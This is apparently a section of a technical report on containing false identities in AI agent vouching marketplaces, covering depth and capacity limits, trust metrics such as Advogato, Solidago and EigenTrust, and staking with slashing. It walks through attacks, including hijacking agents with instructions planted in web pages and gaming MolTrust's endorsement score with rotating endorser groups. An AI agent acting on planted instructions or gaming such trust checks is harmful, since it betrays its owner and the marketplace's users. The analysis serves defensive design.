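Fading scores do little to contain a captured voucher, because the number of agents can grow faster than the trust in each one shrinks. If each agent vouches for b others and each step multiplies the score by δ, the scores at depth d add up to (b × δ)^d. For b = 5 and δ = 0.8, the totals at the first three depths are 4, 16 and 64. The totals shrink with depth only if δ is below 1/b, which is 0.2 here, and an honest agent at depth 2 would then score less than 0.04.

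Adding up scores from several paths creates another security risk. OpenPGP lets signers assign an amount of trust from 0 to 120, and according to Sequoia PGP, amounts from several sources can accumulate. An attacker with enough distant identities could combine their weak vouches into a strong one, unless those identities have to share a fixed total.

### Narrowing authority at each link

Narrowing limits what each new agent may do. In Asor's draft, for example, a parent with the permission "crm.*", which covers everything in a customer database, can give its child "crm.read". If the parent may fetch at most 5,000 rows, the child must also have a limit, no higher than 5,000. The child's permission can't expire later than the parent's. A verifier compares every pair of neighbouring links, because checking only the last pair would miss an agent in the middle that had granted itself more.

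Older systems may not carry restrictions down the whole chain. According to *Scoped trust (signatures)*, the previous OpenPGP standard appeared to apply its text patterns, which limit the addresses an introducer can vouch for, only to one-level trust signatures. An introducer appointed for one company's addresses might then have been able to appoint another introducer without that restriction.

A vouch already has to keep its purpose within those of the vouches above it, and it should also expire no later than they do. If B's right to vouch ends in June, B shouldn't be able to issue a vouch that lasts until July. But there is no good reason to require each vouch to be strictly narrower than the one above it, because a good booking agent may know another that is just as good.

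Narrowing does not limit the number of identities. A captured voucher with no other limits could admit a thousand agents, each with a slightly smaller purpose. Narrowing also doesn't reduce the voucher's own authority. Asor points out that a parent's token remains valid after the parent issues a narrower one, so whoever controls the parent still has the broader authority.

Pidlisnyi's spending rule goes further, because everyone below a delegation shares one budget. In the draft's sample record, an agent may spend $50 at a time and $100 in total, with two more links allowed. If an attacker captured that agent and admitted 30 identities, the whole group could still spend no more than $100. This protects much better than a depth limit, but only against losses that a system can count. It also requires a single consistent ledger, since two agents could otherwise spend the same $100 at once.

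A marketplace will probably need to combine these methods. A hard limit on the right to vouch controls how far the scheme can spread, narrowing limits what each agent can do, and a shared budget limits the total loss. Fading scores are most useful for choosing between agents that have already passed those checks.

### Choosing a depth

The designer can start with the chains that honest agents need. If the root checks a company, the company checks a department, and the department vouches for a typical newcomer, the depth is 3. Adding a spare level for convenience increases the risk, because attackers can use it too.

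Reliability then sets an upper limit. If each vouch has a chance f of being bad, the sum-of-failures rule gives:

maximum depth = (1 − required reliability) / f, rounded down

With f = 5% and a required reliability of 85%, the maximum length is 3. With f = 1%, it is 15. Reliability can't be the only test, because a chain of 15 may be sound, but at a breadth of five the scheme could have billions of places for an attacker to fill. The exposure calculation in the previous section will usually give a lower limit, and the designer should use whichever is lowest.

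If honest agents need more depth than these limits allow, more checking by the root is usually a better answer than a longer chain. Compare two ways of building a marketplace of about the same size, with p = 1% and independent captures:

| | Depth 3, breadth 5 | Depth 2, breadth 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted agents | 155 | 156 |
| Agents the root must check | 5 | 12 |
| Vouchers | 30 | 12 |
| Chance of at least one capture | 26% | 11% |
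| Most that one capture can admit | 30 | 12 |
| Average false identities | 2.75 | 1.44 |

Seven more checks by the root roughly halve the expected damage. A longer chain makes sense only when the root lacks the resources for these checks, or when agents further down know things about newcomers that the root could not find out.

### Signs that the limit is wrong

Heavy relaying by agents at the maximum depth is the clearest sign that a limit is too tight. The operator can't see relaying directly, but an agent that relays may handle far more work than similar agents higher in the chain, answer more slowly because each job takes an extra trip, or produce results that don't match its declared model. None of these is proof, since a busy agent may just be popular.

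Vouches just above the limit can also reveal that real chains are longer than the recorded ones. This is the case if B keeps vouching for agents that C found and the attached tests came from C. Rejected chains also provide information, but only if verifiers record length as the reason for rejection, as Gaddam proposed.

The operator can test whether the limit is causing relaying by allowing one more level for a single low-risk purpose for a month. If relaying falls, the limit was probably the cause. If not, agents may be hiding their helpers for another reason, such as to resell cheap work at a higher price.

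Karp's logged exceptions could work here too, but a written reason for breaking the limit shouldn't be enough to admit an agent, because an attacker can easily supply one. The newcomer could do small, reversible jobs while it waits for the root to check it. It would not be allowed to vouch for others in the meantime, and if it passed, it would join at depth 1.

A limit can also be too loose. If vouchers at the deepest level allowed to vouch approve more of the operator's fake applicants than vouchers near the root do, the chain has grown past the point where vouchers can judge applicants reliably. The operator should remove that level's right to vouch, even if no attack has happened yet.

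## Limiting how many agents a voucher can admit

The simplest way to limit the damage from a captured voucher is to cap how many agents it can vouch for, for example at five. But the false identities it admits can each vouch for five more. If the maximum depth is 3, a captured agent at depth 1 can bring in 30 identities without breaking the cap, five at depth 2 and 25 at depth 3. The cap also restricts honest agents, so one that has tested forty good booking agents can vouch for only five of them.

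A limit works better if it covers everyone below a voucher. Suppose A has twelve places, and its vouchees, their vouchees and so on all have to draw on the same twelve. An attacker who captures A can then admit at most twelve identities, however many it creates. Levien (2004), in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, calls this the "bottleneck property", meaning that the total trust that crosses a vouch should hardly change, whatever the vouchee does afterwards. Levien conjectures that every attack-resistant trust metric has the property, but offers no proof.

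A rule that assesses each newcomer separately can't limit how many agents a voucher admits, because every extra identity brings in extra trust. The identities have to compete for places or for shares of a score.

### Advogato's limited places

Levien built Advogato, a community website for free software developers that opened in November 1999. Members certified one another, and a trust metric worked out from the certifications who could post articles. They were people, not AI agents, but the metric needs only a root and a graph of vouches. It works like this:

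1. Give each agent a capacity that shrinks with its distance from the root. On the live site, according to Ruderman (2004), in *A comparison of two trust metrics*, the root had 800, agents at distances 1 and 2 had 200 each, and agents at distance 3 had 50.
2. Send units of trust outward from the root along the vouches. An agent keeps one unit for itself and can pass on the rest, up to its capacity minus one.
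3. Find the maximum flow, which is the largest number of units that can leave the root and end up with agents, at most one each.
4. Accept every agent that keeps a unit.

Software can do this with a standard maximum-flow algorithm by splitting each agent into two halves. For an agent with capacity c, a pipe of capacity 1 runs from the first half to a common drain, and a pipe of capacity c − 1 runs from the first half to the second. The agent's vouches leave from the second half and have no limit of their own, so an agent may vouch for any number of others.

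The guarantee concerns honest agents that have vouched for the attacker's identities, whether someone captured them or merely fooled them:

false identities accepted ≤ sum of (capacity − 1) over all the deceived agents

This holds because trust can pass from the root and the honest agents to the attacker only through vouches from deceived honest agents. Each deceived agent keeps one unit before passing any on, so it can send the attacker at most its capacity minus one. Each false identity needs one unit to be admitted, so the total that deceived agents can send limits how many get in. The formula doesn't depend on how many identities the attacker creates or on the vouches they give one another.

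The bound is firm but can be large. With the live site's capacities, an attacker who deceived one member at distance 1 could get 199 false accounts accepted, a quarter of all the accounts the metric could accept.

### A small graph worked by hand

In an example marketplace, the root has vouched for A and F, A has vouched for B, G and H, and B has vouched for C. The root has a capacity of 11, agents at depth 1 have a capacity of 5, those at depth 2 have 2, and those at depth 3 have 1.

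The root keeps one unit and can pass on ten. A receives five, keeps one, and sends two to B and one each to G and H. B keeps one and passes the other to C. F keeps one and has nobody to pass units to, so its capacity for four more goes unused. All six agents get in.

Now an attacker tricks B into vouching for a thousand false identities. B still has only one unit to pass on, and C must compete with all of them for it. At most one false identity gets in, and if it does, C loses its place. If F had also vouched for C, C could have drawn its unit from F and stayed.

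| Deceived agents | Most false identities | Honest agents at risk of losing their places |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | C |
| A | 4 | B, G, H and C |
| F | 4 | None |
| B and F | 1 + 4 = 5 | C |

An attack through F would be harder to notice than one through A, even though the two look equally dangerous in the table. To fill A's places, the attacker has to push out honest agents, which will complain. F has four empty places, which the attacker can fill without pushing out any agents.

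When honest and false vouchees at the same distance compete, the outcome depends on the order in which the software tries them. Trying the oldest vouches first would protect established agents, because the algorithm never takes back a unit that an agent has kept.

A shared budget can allow as many identities as the caps it replaces. At depth 1, a capacity of 31 allows the same 30 identities as a breadth of five and a maximum depth of 3. But the designer can set the capacity directly and lower it without shortening chains or telling honest agents how many others they may vouch for.

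### What happened on the live site

Advogato had three ranks: Apprentice, Journeyer and Master. The software ran the metric once for each rank, using only certifications at that rank or above, and gave each member the highest rank at which the metric accepted them.

About 18 months after the launch, Levien reported more than 1,000 active accounts and an extremely low level of trolling and spam, which he called "strong anecdotal evidence" that the metric worked. The evidence is anecdotal because there was no similar site without the metric for comparison, and a forum for free software developers may not have attracted many spammers. In a later chapter, also called *Attack-Resistant Trust Metrics*, Levien (2009) concluded that the site's metrics had met their goals, but that good results depend on matching the metric's assumptions to how the site actually works.

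One well-known fake account used the name "rms", the initials of Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement. Ruderman found that by December 2004, 288 members had certified it as a Master, the fourth-highest total on the site, and the metric ranked it as one. At least one member was fairly sure the account wasn't Stallman's but certified it anyway, feeling that the real Stallman deserved the honour. The flow bound still held, because it limits how many false accounts get in but doesn't keep out a particular one that hundreds of people vouch for.

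Ruderman also noticed that Advogato used the same certifications to filter members' diaries, which encouraged people to certify entertaining writers instead of competent programmers. Friends felt pressure to overrate one another. A purpose field would have helped with the diary problem. For AI agents, the "rms" case suggests that a voucher should test the agent itself, since an impostor may have only a familiar name.

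### Raising capacities during an attack

Ruderman's post *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* explains a gap in the proof. The bound uses the deceived agents' capacities after the attack, but the effort needed to deceive them depends on their capacities before it. These can differ because capacity depends on an agent's distance from the root, which a new vouch can shorten.

In Ruderman's example, capacities fall from 400 to 100, 25, 8, 2 and 1 at successive distances. The attacker deceives one agent with a capacity of 400 and 400 agents with a capacity of 1. If the effort needed to deceive an agent equals its capacity, the total effort is 800, and the bound appears to be 399 false identities. The attacker then gets the agent with a capacity of 400 to vouch for a false identity, which vouches for the other 400 agents. They are now two steps from the first agent, so each one's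 capacity rises to 25 and the bound rises to 400 × 24 + 399 = 9,999.

That figure is a maximum. The cheap agents would need a lot of spare trust from their other vouchers to reach it, because the expensive agent can still pass on only 399 units. The loophole is still real. A reader, Matt Brubeck, objected that the proof might assume that an attacker can only make honest agents vouch for false ones. Ruderman answered that the attack works even under that assumption, because a false identity can do the rest of the vouching, and Brubeck agreed.

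A vouching scheme can close the gap by requiring the operator to review each new vouch before it can raise an existing agent's capacity. The bound then applies to the capacities the attacker started with.

Ruderman's other complaint is harder to fix. An agent four steps from the root may have four times the capacity of an agent five steps away, but there is little reason to think it is four times as hard to trick. AI agents at every depth could be equally easy to trick, because they may all run the same model.

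### Solidago's vouches for nobody

Ruderman preferred a version of PageRank in which every random walk starts from a trusted page. If a walk stops at each page with probability p, false pages can collect at most 1/p − 1 times the score that the deceived pages had before the attack. With p = 0.15, the limit is about 5.7 times that score. The bound uses scores from before the attack, so it doesn't have Advogato's gap.

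Solidago (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) adapts this idea to vouching. It has run since September 2023 on Tournesol, where people compare YouTube videos to say which deserve a wider audience. Its users and vouchers are people rather than software agents.

A voucher can't create trust if it has only a fixed amount to divide among its vouchees. But then a second vouch halves the value of the first, which gives people a reason not to vouch. Solidago reduces this effect with a "sink vouch". Each user implicitly gives five vouches to nobody, so a user with k vouchees gives each of them a weight of 1/(k + 5), or k/(k + 5) in total.

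| Vouchees | Weight of each vouch | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.0095 | 0.95 |

A second vouch now reduces the first by only a seventh. Someone who vouches for a hundred accounts gives each almost nothing, and the total they give never reaches 1.

An algorithm called LipschiTrust then carries trust along the vouches. Users with a validated email address at a domain where people can't easily open many accounts, such as that of the World Health Organization, start with a trust of 1, and everyone else starts with 0. The algorithm repeats this calculation until the scores settle:

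trust = starting trust + 0.8 × sum of (voucher's trust × weight of the vouch), capped at 1

If A has a trust of 1 and vouches only for B, B gets 0.8 × 1/6, or about 0.13. If B vouches only for C, C gets about 0.02.

Hoang and colleagues prove that a user's vouches can change everyone's trust by a total of at most 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4 times the trust the user would have without them. This is Ruderman's formula with p = 0.2. Because the algorithm caps each user's trust at 1, no user can add more than 4 in total, however many false accounts they create and however those accounts vouch for one another. In related algorithms without the cap, a very popular user could gain and misuse far more influence.

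The guarantee limits total trust but not the number of accounts that receive it, since anyone with a path of vouches from a trusted user scores above zero. This is acceptable for Tournesol because it uses trust to weight votes. A marketplace that has to accept or reject agents needs a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a captured voucher could get at most 4 / 0.1 = 40 false identities accepted. But an honest A with a trust of 1 could raise only three vouchees to 0.1 with its vouches alone, and C would fall well below the threshold.

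### When attack edges are few

Other defences look for the boundary between honest and false members. SybilGuard, by Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006), and its successor SybilLimit, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues (2008), assume a social network in which an attacker can create any number of false accounts but has trouble befriending honest people. Few links, called attack edges, then connect the false accounts to the honest ones.

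SybilGuard and SybilLimit both send routes through the network along randomly chosen links, and a member accepts a stranger if their routes meet in the right way. Routes that start among honest people mostly stay there and meet often, while a false account's route has to cross an attack edge first. Each attack edge lets in at most roughly as many false accounts as there are steps in a route. SybilLimit improved on SybilGuard by using many short routes instead of a few long ones.

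Here are the guarantees for n honest members, leaving out constant factors and using logarithms to base 2:

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| False accounts per attack edge | √n × log n | log n |
| The same for a million members | 20,000 | 20 |
| Attack edges must stay well below | √n / log n | n / log n |
| The same for a million members | 50 | 50,000 |

In experiments with a million-member network, SybilLimit accepted around 200 times fewer false accounts than SybilGuard. These guarantees are for large networks, though, and would mean little for a marketplace of 155 agents.

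Such a limit works only if attack edges are rare, and on at least one real network they weren't. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011), Yang, Wilson and colleagues studied more than 600,000 false accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network. Most had no links to other false accounts but had made friends with real users. If every false account has an honest friend, there are at least as many attack edges as false accounts, so a limit of 20 accounts per edge excludes none of them.

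Viswanath, Post and colleagues compared several of these defences in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (2010) and found that all of them work by detecting the community around a trusted member. An honest group with few links to that community therefore looks like a cluster of false accounts, while an attacker who seeks links close to the trusted member looks honest.

A vouch should be harder to get than a friend on Renren, particularly if vouchers have to attach a test, because accepting a friend request there took little effort. But nobody has measured how many attack edges an agent marketplace would have. AI agents can also send tailored requests to thousands of vouchers, and honest agents from a new company or country may well form the kind of separate cluster that these defences reject. Using the defences to flag clusters for review would be safer than using them to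 decide who gets in.

### EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published EigenTrust in 2003 for file-sharing networks. Each peer rates the peers it has dealt with and scales its ratings to add up to 1, so rating more peers doesn't give it more influence. The algorithm then repeats this step:

new score = (1 − α) × (ratings received, weighted by the raters' scores) + α × starting share

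The starting shares go to a few pre-trusted peers, which act as roots. The weight α sets how strongly the scores return to them at each step.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, tested EigenTrust in a simulated network of agents. When a group of malicious agents worked together within a single topic, their attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time against EigenTrust with pre-trusted peers, and 14.1% of the time when there was no reputation system and clients chose providers at random. EigenTrust did worse than random choice when it had no pre-trusted peers and spread starting shares evenly over everyone, with attacks succeeding 23.0% of the time.

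The main experiment used 100 agents and five topics. Malicious agents earned good reputations in code generation, with some help from each other's ratings, and then moved to security reviews and gave bad service.

| Method | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 21.8% |
| One EigenTrust score for all topics, with pre-trusted peers | 37.6% |
| Separate EigenTrust scores for each topic, with pre-trusted peers | 21.6% |
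| The proposed method, MG-EigenTrust | 2.9% |
| MG-EigenTrust without financial penalties | 33.3% |

The pre-trusted peers were honest throughout, but they couldn't stop a reputation earned at one job from counting towards another. A vouching scheme would have the same problem if it used one budget or score for all purposes. It needs a separate one for each purpose.

MG-EigenTrust replaces the fixed pre-trusted peers with starting shares based on each agent's stake and its record in related topics. Without the method's penalties, attacks succeeded more often than with random choice, so the starting shares weren't enough on their own. The penalties depended on a simulated supply of verified evidence of fraud. The method's false-positive rate was 54.9%, which Zhang and colleagues say would need tuning before deployment.

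### Endorsements in MolTrust's specification

In the June 2026 draft of its technical specification, MolTrust (2026) sets rules for how AI agents endorse, or in effect vouch for, one another. An endorsement covers one field of activity, such as travel, and lasts 90 days by default and a year at most. The endorser must state the basis for the endorsement, such as recorded dealings with the agent, and can have only one active endorsement per agent in each field. An agent gets no score until three different identities have endorsed it.

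These are sensible rules for individual endorsements, but none of them limits how many agents one endorser may endorse. The suggested scoring formula doesn't divide an endorser's influence either. Leaving out a bonus for recorded dealings, it is:

score = 0.6 × direct score + 0.3 × endorsers' average score + 0.1 × variety bonus − overlap penalty

The direct score is an average of the endorsers' declared confidence, reduced with age and weighted by the endorsers' own scores. Suppose an attacker captures three endorsers that each score 90 and has all three endorse a thousand false identities with full confidence. Each identity gets 60 points from the direct score, 27 from the endorsers' average and 0.5 for being active in one field, for a total of 87.5. The overlap penalty applies when two agents have nearly the same endorsers, and it takes off its maximum of 6 points here because the endorsers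 are identical. Each false identity therefore scores 81.5, which is grade A.

Weaker endorsers would work almost as well. If all three endorsers have the same score, the weights cancel out and the direct score is still 100. Three endorsers with scores of only 20 would give each false identity a score of 60.5, just above the hotel agent's minimum of 60 in the specification's worked example.

The attacker can also avoid the overlap penalty. Twenty false identities from the first round can form 1,140 different groups of three. If each group endorses one new identity, any two new identities share at most two of their four combined endorsers, an overlap of 0.5. The penalty starts at 0.7.

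The specification's roadmap also includes flagging agents with very similar endorsers for manual review, with a 10-point deduction for those active in fewer than three fields. Fees, such as the specification's example of $5 per credential, would make the attack more expensive. MolTrust calls the formula a heuristic, not a guarantee against manipulation, and concedes that a patient attacker with enough money could still build convincing clusters. Other operators may use a different formula. Dividing each endorser's weight among its endorsees, with a sink vouch as in Solidago, would give the score the bottleneck property it lacks.

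### Asking for several independent vouches

The idea behind MolTrust's minimum of three endorsers is sound, because requiring several vouches raises the number of victims an attacker needs. *Attack-Resistance of Computational Trust Models* rates trust metrics by this number and gives examples that fail after a single stolen key.

Requiring several vouches hinders attackers who can only fool vouchers more than those who can capture them. Suppose the rule asks for q vouches. An attacker who captures q accepted vouchers can have them vouch for as many identities as it likes. Fooling a voucher yields only one bad vouch at a time, so an attacker who relies on deception must first get q vouchers of its own accepted. Each of those needs q vouches, so the attack takes q² deceptions. With q = 3, the attacker needs three captures or nine deceptions, whereas one capture or one deception is enough when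 the rule asks for a single vouch. Levien derives both figures as upper limits on the number of captures or deceptions that any metric judging each newcomer separately can force an attacker to make, where q is the smallest number of vouches that any accepted agent has.

Requiring several vouches makes the first false identity more expensive, while a shared budget limits how many can follow, so a scheme needs both.

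The figures also assume that the vouchers are independent. In the small graph, C might have vouches from B, G and H, but all three got in through A. An attacker who captures A can create three more vouchers just like them, so C's three vouches are worth little more than one from A. Reiter and Stubblebine proposed an early remedy, which counts only paths from the root to the newcomer that share no intermediate agents. Counting such paths is hard in theory when their length is also limited, but Levien reports that an experimental server performed reasonably well in practice. With a maximum depth of 3, the count should be quick.

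Vouchers on separate paths can still be compromised together if they share an owner, a model or a key server, so these should differ too. Each voucher should also have run its own test of the newcomer, because three agents that read the same directory entry have made only one independent check.

MolTrust's rule requires only three different identities, which could all belong to one company.

The root also limits how many independent vouches a newcomer can have. Every separate path must start with a different agent at depth 1, so if the root has vouched only for A and F, no agent further down can have more than two independent vouches. A marketplace that wants three for each newcomer needs a root that checks at least three agents itself, and preferably several more.

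### What tight limits cost honest newcomers

A metric that no attacker can beat is easy to design. Ruderman gives the example of one that accepts only the root, which is perfectly safe but useless. Every limit in this section likewise makes a scheme somewhat safer but less useful.

Advogato's metric could accept at most 800 members at a time, because that was the root's capacity. Network Repository's *advogato (Miscellaneous Networks)*, a copy of the site's certification graph, has about 5,200 accounts. The two figures may come from different dates, and many of the accounts were probably inactive, but a fixed limit will eventually exclude honest members of a growing community.

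Raising the total in advance creates spare places, which an attacker can fill as easily as an honest newcomer can. In the small graph, F has four spare places. If the operator expects F to bring in one agent this month, it could cut F's capacity from 5 to 2, so that an attacker who captured F could admit only one false identity instead of four. The operator could raise the capacity again as F uses its places, but only after checking some of the agents that F admitted. Otherwise a patient attacker could gain more capacity by first filling the few available places with well-behaved false identities.

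Requiring several vouches probably burdens newcomers more than any other limit. Suppose an honest agent approaches five vouchers, and each has a 30% chance of taking the time to test it and vouch for it. The agent has an 83% chance of getting at least one vouch but only a 16% chance of getting at least three. An attacker with money and patience can keep asking, or buy the vouches, so the rule may exclude small honest operators more reliably than determined attackers. It also makes accepted agents more vulnerable, since losing one voucher can leave them below the minimum.

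There are ways to reduce these drawbacks without giving up the limits. MolTrust lets a registry operator give new agents a temporary bonus, which shrinks with time and with each endorsement from an ordinary agent. The bonus disappears after 90 days, after ten such endorsements, or after a combination of the two, such as 45 days and five endorsements. It helps only the newcomers that the operator chooses, so the operator is in effect acting as a root.

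On each video, Solidago gives users with too little trust some extra voting weight, which can total at most 2 plus a tenth of the trusted users' combined weight. If the trusted weight is 30, the untrusted users share up to 5, however many there are. A marketplace could similarly reserve a fixed amount of cheap, reversible work for agents that nobody has vouched for. False identities could still crowd out honest newcomers from this work, but they couldn't do much damage outside it.

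A budget can also refill over time. Levien proposed this for limiting spam but had not built it. An empty budget regains about 63% of its maximum after one period, refilling more slowly as it fills. With a maximum of five vouches and a period of a month, a voucher that used all five at once would have three more a month later. Honest vouchers could go on admitting newcomers indefinitely, while an attacker would get five identities in quickly and then have to wait. Since a refilling budget doesn't limit the total number of vouches over time, it protects the marketplace only if someone is likely to notice the capture within a few months, or if old vouches expire about as fast as the budget refills.

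## Making vouchers pay for bad vouches

Limits on depth and breadth contain the damage from a bad vouch, but they don't give anyone a reason to avoid issuing one. An owner who sells B's vouch for a few dollars loses nothing when the buyer turns out to be a thief. Staking is meant to change that. The voucher puts up money or part of its reputation with each vouch and loses some or all of it if the vouchee misbehaves. Blockchain developers call this penalty slashing.

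Penalties made a large difference in Zhang and colleagues' simulated agent network, but a real marketplace would have to find its own evidence of fraud.

### When betrayal still pays

Suppose an attacker owns a voucher and uses it to admit n false identities, each of which steals an amount g before anyone reacts. The marketplace traces the fraud to the voucher with probability q. If it does, the attacker keeps the money but loses the stake, S, and has to abandon an identity worth V. That value is the future profit from staying honest, minus what a fresh identity could earn. The attack pays on average if:

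n × g > q × (S + V)

To prevent this, the stake must be at least:

S = n × g / q − V

With $20 stolen per admitted identity, a 50% chance of detection and a voucher whose own identity is worth $200, a voucher that can admit 30 identities needs a stake of $1,000. A voucher that can admit only five needs no stake, because the risk of losing its own identity is enough to deter it. If there is no limit on admissions, no fixed stake is large enough.

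A separate stake for each vouch solves that problem, because the attacker has to pay again for every identity. Each stake must then be at least g/q, or $40 in this example, if we ignore the value of the voucher's identity. The rule must also apply to vouches that the false identities issue, or the attacker could pay for one identity and get the rest free.

All of this assumes the attacker owns the stake. Someone who steals B's key or plants instructions in a page B reads loses nothing when the marketplace slashes B's stake, because the money belongs to B's owner. Staking doesn't deter these hijackers directly, but it gives owners a reason to protect their agents. Staking works better against bought vouches, because an owner who expects to lose a $40 stake half the time should refuse any bribe below $20.

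A marketplace can also reduce the amount a dishonest seller can steal. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026) presents a draft contract format for agents that buy and sell work. Its sample contract has a price of $180 and a seller's bond of only $18. The bond can be small because a neutral service holds the payment until a verifier has passed the work, so a seller whose work fails doesn't get paid.

Holding back payment doesn't help when an agent needs the client's money to do the job, as a currency trader does. In a framework reported by Fortune (2026), holding back payment is enough for a slide deck or a report, but jobs that involve access to a client's funds also need an underwriter, who charges a premium and reimburses the client if the agent fails.

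### Microsoft's sponsorship scheme

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source set of tools for controlling AI agents, includes a vouching scheme with slashing. Agent Hypervisor, the component that runs the scheme, gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1 and places it in one of the four rings described earlier. A score above 0.60 admits an agent to Ring 2, where it can take reversible actions. Other agents start in Ring 3, which is read-only.

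In the example in Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor*, a sponsor that scores 0.92 backs an agent that scores 0.45, and the agent gains access to Ring 2. If the agent then violates its declared intent, the software takes collateral from the sponsor, moves the agent to Ring 3 and quarantines it.

The description of an earlier version, PyPI's *Agent Hypervisor*, on the public index of Python packages, includes the formula for the boost:

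effective score = own score + ω × reputation the sponsor bonds

The description doesn't give a value for the weight ω. The agent in the example needs a boost of more than 0.15, so its sponsor must bond just over 0.15 if ω is 1, or just over 0.30 if ω is 0.5. By default, that version let a sponsor bond at most 80% of its score, or 0.736 for a sponsor with a score of 0.92. If each bond backs one agent, the sponsor could support four such agents if ω is 1 but only two if ω is 0.5.

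The current documentation lists the default limit on a voucher's total liability as "None". Operators can set a limit, and the sample code uses 1,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, that limit would never take effect. It may be meant for a different scale, since the software can connect to a scoring system that runs up to 1,000, but then the limit would equal a voucher's entire reputation. Operators should set their own limit and test that it works.

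Neither description specifies how much a violation lowers the sponsor's score, whether penalties stop at some minimum score, or how many levels up the chain they can reach. Microsoft's diagram shows penalties reaching two sponsors of the offending agent and no further. But Siddique's post announcing the software, *Engineering the Agent Hypervisor*, describes slashing that lowers the score of every agent in the vouching chain. In that account, agents vouch each time they hand over work, so a chain could include many agents that never chose to sponsor anyone.

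Microsoft's May 2026 specification sets a default quarantine of five minutes and lists the failure of a connected agent as one possible reason for it. But the reference software only records the quarantine, and Microsoft leaves runtime enforcement to future versions. Moving the offending agent to Ring 3 restricts it more, because by default that ring has no access to the network or the file system. The specification recommends but doesn't require this move when a score falls, so an operator should check that it happens.

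### How one penalty becomes many

Slashing can remove far more agents than misbehaved. To see how, take the part of the small marketplace in which A has vouched for B, G and H, and B has vouched for C. Microsoft's published rules leave some gaps, so assume the following:

- A scores 0.92, and the other four score 0.45 on their own.
- Each sponsor bonds 0.20 per vouchee, which raises the vouchee to 0.65 (ω = 1).
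- A sponsor loses the whole bond if the vouchee misbehaves.
- An agent needs a score above 0.60 to sponsor others.

G and H run the same model, and one malicious web page fools them both. A loses two bonds and falls to 0.52, too low to sponsor anyone. B therefore loses its backing and drops to 0.45, and C, which depended on B, also drops to 0.45. All five agents are now below the threshold, although B and C did nothing wrong. If G alone had misbehaved, A would still have had 0.72 and the cascade would not have started.

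The older default limit of 80% wouldn't have prevented this, because A had bonded only 0.60 in total. A sponsor is sure to stay above the threshold only if its bonds add up to less than the difference between its score and the threshold. That difference is 0.32 for A, or about 35% of its score, but only 14% for a sponsor with a score of 0.70.

Such a limit could apply either to A's losses or to the total A may bond. If A can lose no more than 0.30, it ends at 0.62 and keeps sponsoring B, so B and C keep their places. But once A has lost 0.30, further bad vouches carry no penalty, and a dishonest A would issue as many as it could. Limiting the total is safer because every vouch is then fully bonded, but A could sponsor only one agent with a bond of 0.20, or two if it cut each bond to 0.155.

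Penalties can also pass up the chain to earlier vouchers. With a breadth of five and a maximum depth of 3, an agent at depth 1 can have 30 others below it. Suppose each of the 30 has a 1% chance of misbehaving in a given month, independently of the others. If the agent at depth 1 is penalized when any of them misbehaves, it has a 26% chance of at least one penalty that month. If penalties stop after one level, it is penalized only for its own five vouchees, and the chance is 5%.

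A one-level limit also has a drawback. By giving B the right to vouch, A declared that B could judge newcomers, so A should lose something if B judges them badly. A reasonable compromise would be for A to lose a small part of what B loses, perhaps a quarter, and for nobody above A to lose anything. The scheme's maximum depth limits the damage in the other direction, since C has no vouchees that could lose their backing.

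### How much spare stake prevents a collapse

*Robust Restaking Networks* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2024) proves a theorem about blockchains that shows how much a margin of safety helps. Ethereum relies on validators, who check transactions and lock up money that they lose if they break certain rules. In restaking, validators use the same money to back other services as well. The paper studies what happens when some of that money suddenly disappears, for example through a software error. The remaining validators may then find it profitable to attack a service. They lose their locked-up money when they attack, which can make further attacks profitable.

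Their theorem requires a margin γ. Any group of validators able to attack a set of services must have stakes worth at least 1 + γ times the profit. Then:

total loss ≤ (1 + 1/γ) × initial loss

To see why, suppose stake D disappears, and validators with a combined stake B then carry out attacks for a profit P. The attacks pay, so P is greater than B. Before the loss, the attackers and the holders of D could have carried out the same attacks together, so the margin guarantees that B + D was at least (1 + γ) × P. That is more than (1 + γ) × B, so B is less than D/γ. Adding D to both sides gives the formula.

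| Margin of attack costs over profits | Most that can be lost in total after a 0.1% loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.3% |
| 100% | 0.2% |

Durvasula and Roughgarden also prove that no better general limit is possible. With a margin, the longest possible series of attacks grows only logarithmically with the number of validators, if they all have equal stakes and each attack follows directly from the one before. Without a margin, it can grow in proportion to the number of validators.

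The theorem is a good argument against setting vouching stakes exactly equal to the expected gain. Suppose 155 agents have posted equal amounts of money and the theorem's conditions hold. With a margin of 10%, losing one stake can lead to the loss of at most 11 stakes, including the first. With a margin of 50%, the maximum is three.

Another of their examples shows the danger of counting the same stake twice. Three validators have one unit of stake each, and each backs two of three services, so every service has two units behind it. An attack on any one service yields one unit. If one validator disappears, the other two can attack all three services together, gaining three units and losing two. Two vouchers who each back C could likewise protect it much less than their stakes suggest if the same stakes also back other agents. EigenCloud's *Introducing* (2024), which describes slashing on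 the restaking service EigenLayer, offers a remedy called Unique Stake, a portion of stake that only one service can slash. A voucher could similarly set aside part of its stake for each agent it vouches for.

But the 1.1% figure does not apply to the cascade from A to C. In the theorem, validators lose more stake only if they choose to attack, while B and C lost their standing automatically. A scheme that stakes money and doesn't tie an agent's admission to its sponsor's score would fit the theorem more closely. Hijacking is also a problem, because a thief who attacks through other people's agents doesn't lose their own stake. And the designer has to know how profitable each attack would be, which Durvasula and Roughgarden take as given. For a voucher that can admit others, that profit includes everything the newcomers could steal.

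### Honest agents may stop vouching

The most obvious objection to slashing is that careful agents will stop vouching for anyone. If a newcomer has a 5% chance of failing and the stake is $40, each vouch costs the voucher $2 on average and may earn it nothing. Siddique expects agents to refuse work from peers with low trust scores, and presents this as a benefit. It is a benefit if those peers are dangerous, but agents would also refuse work from newcomers with no record.

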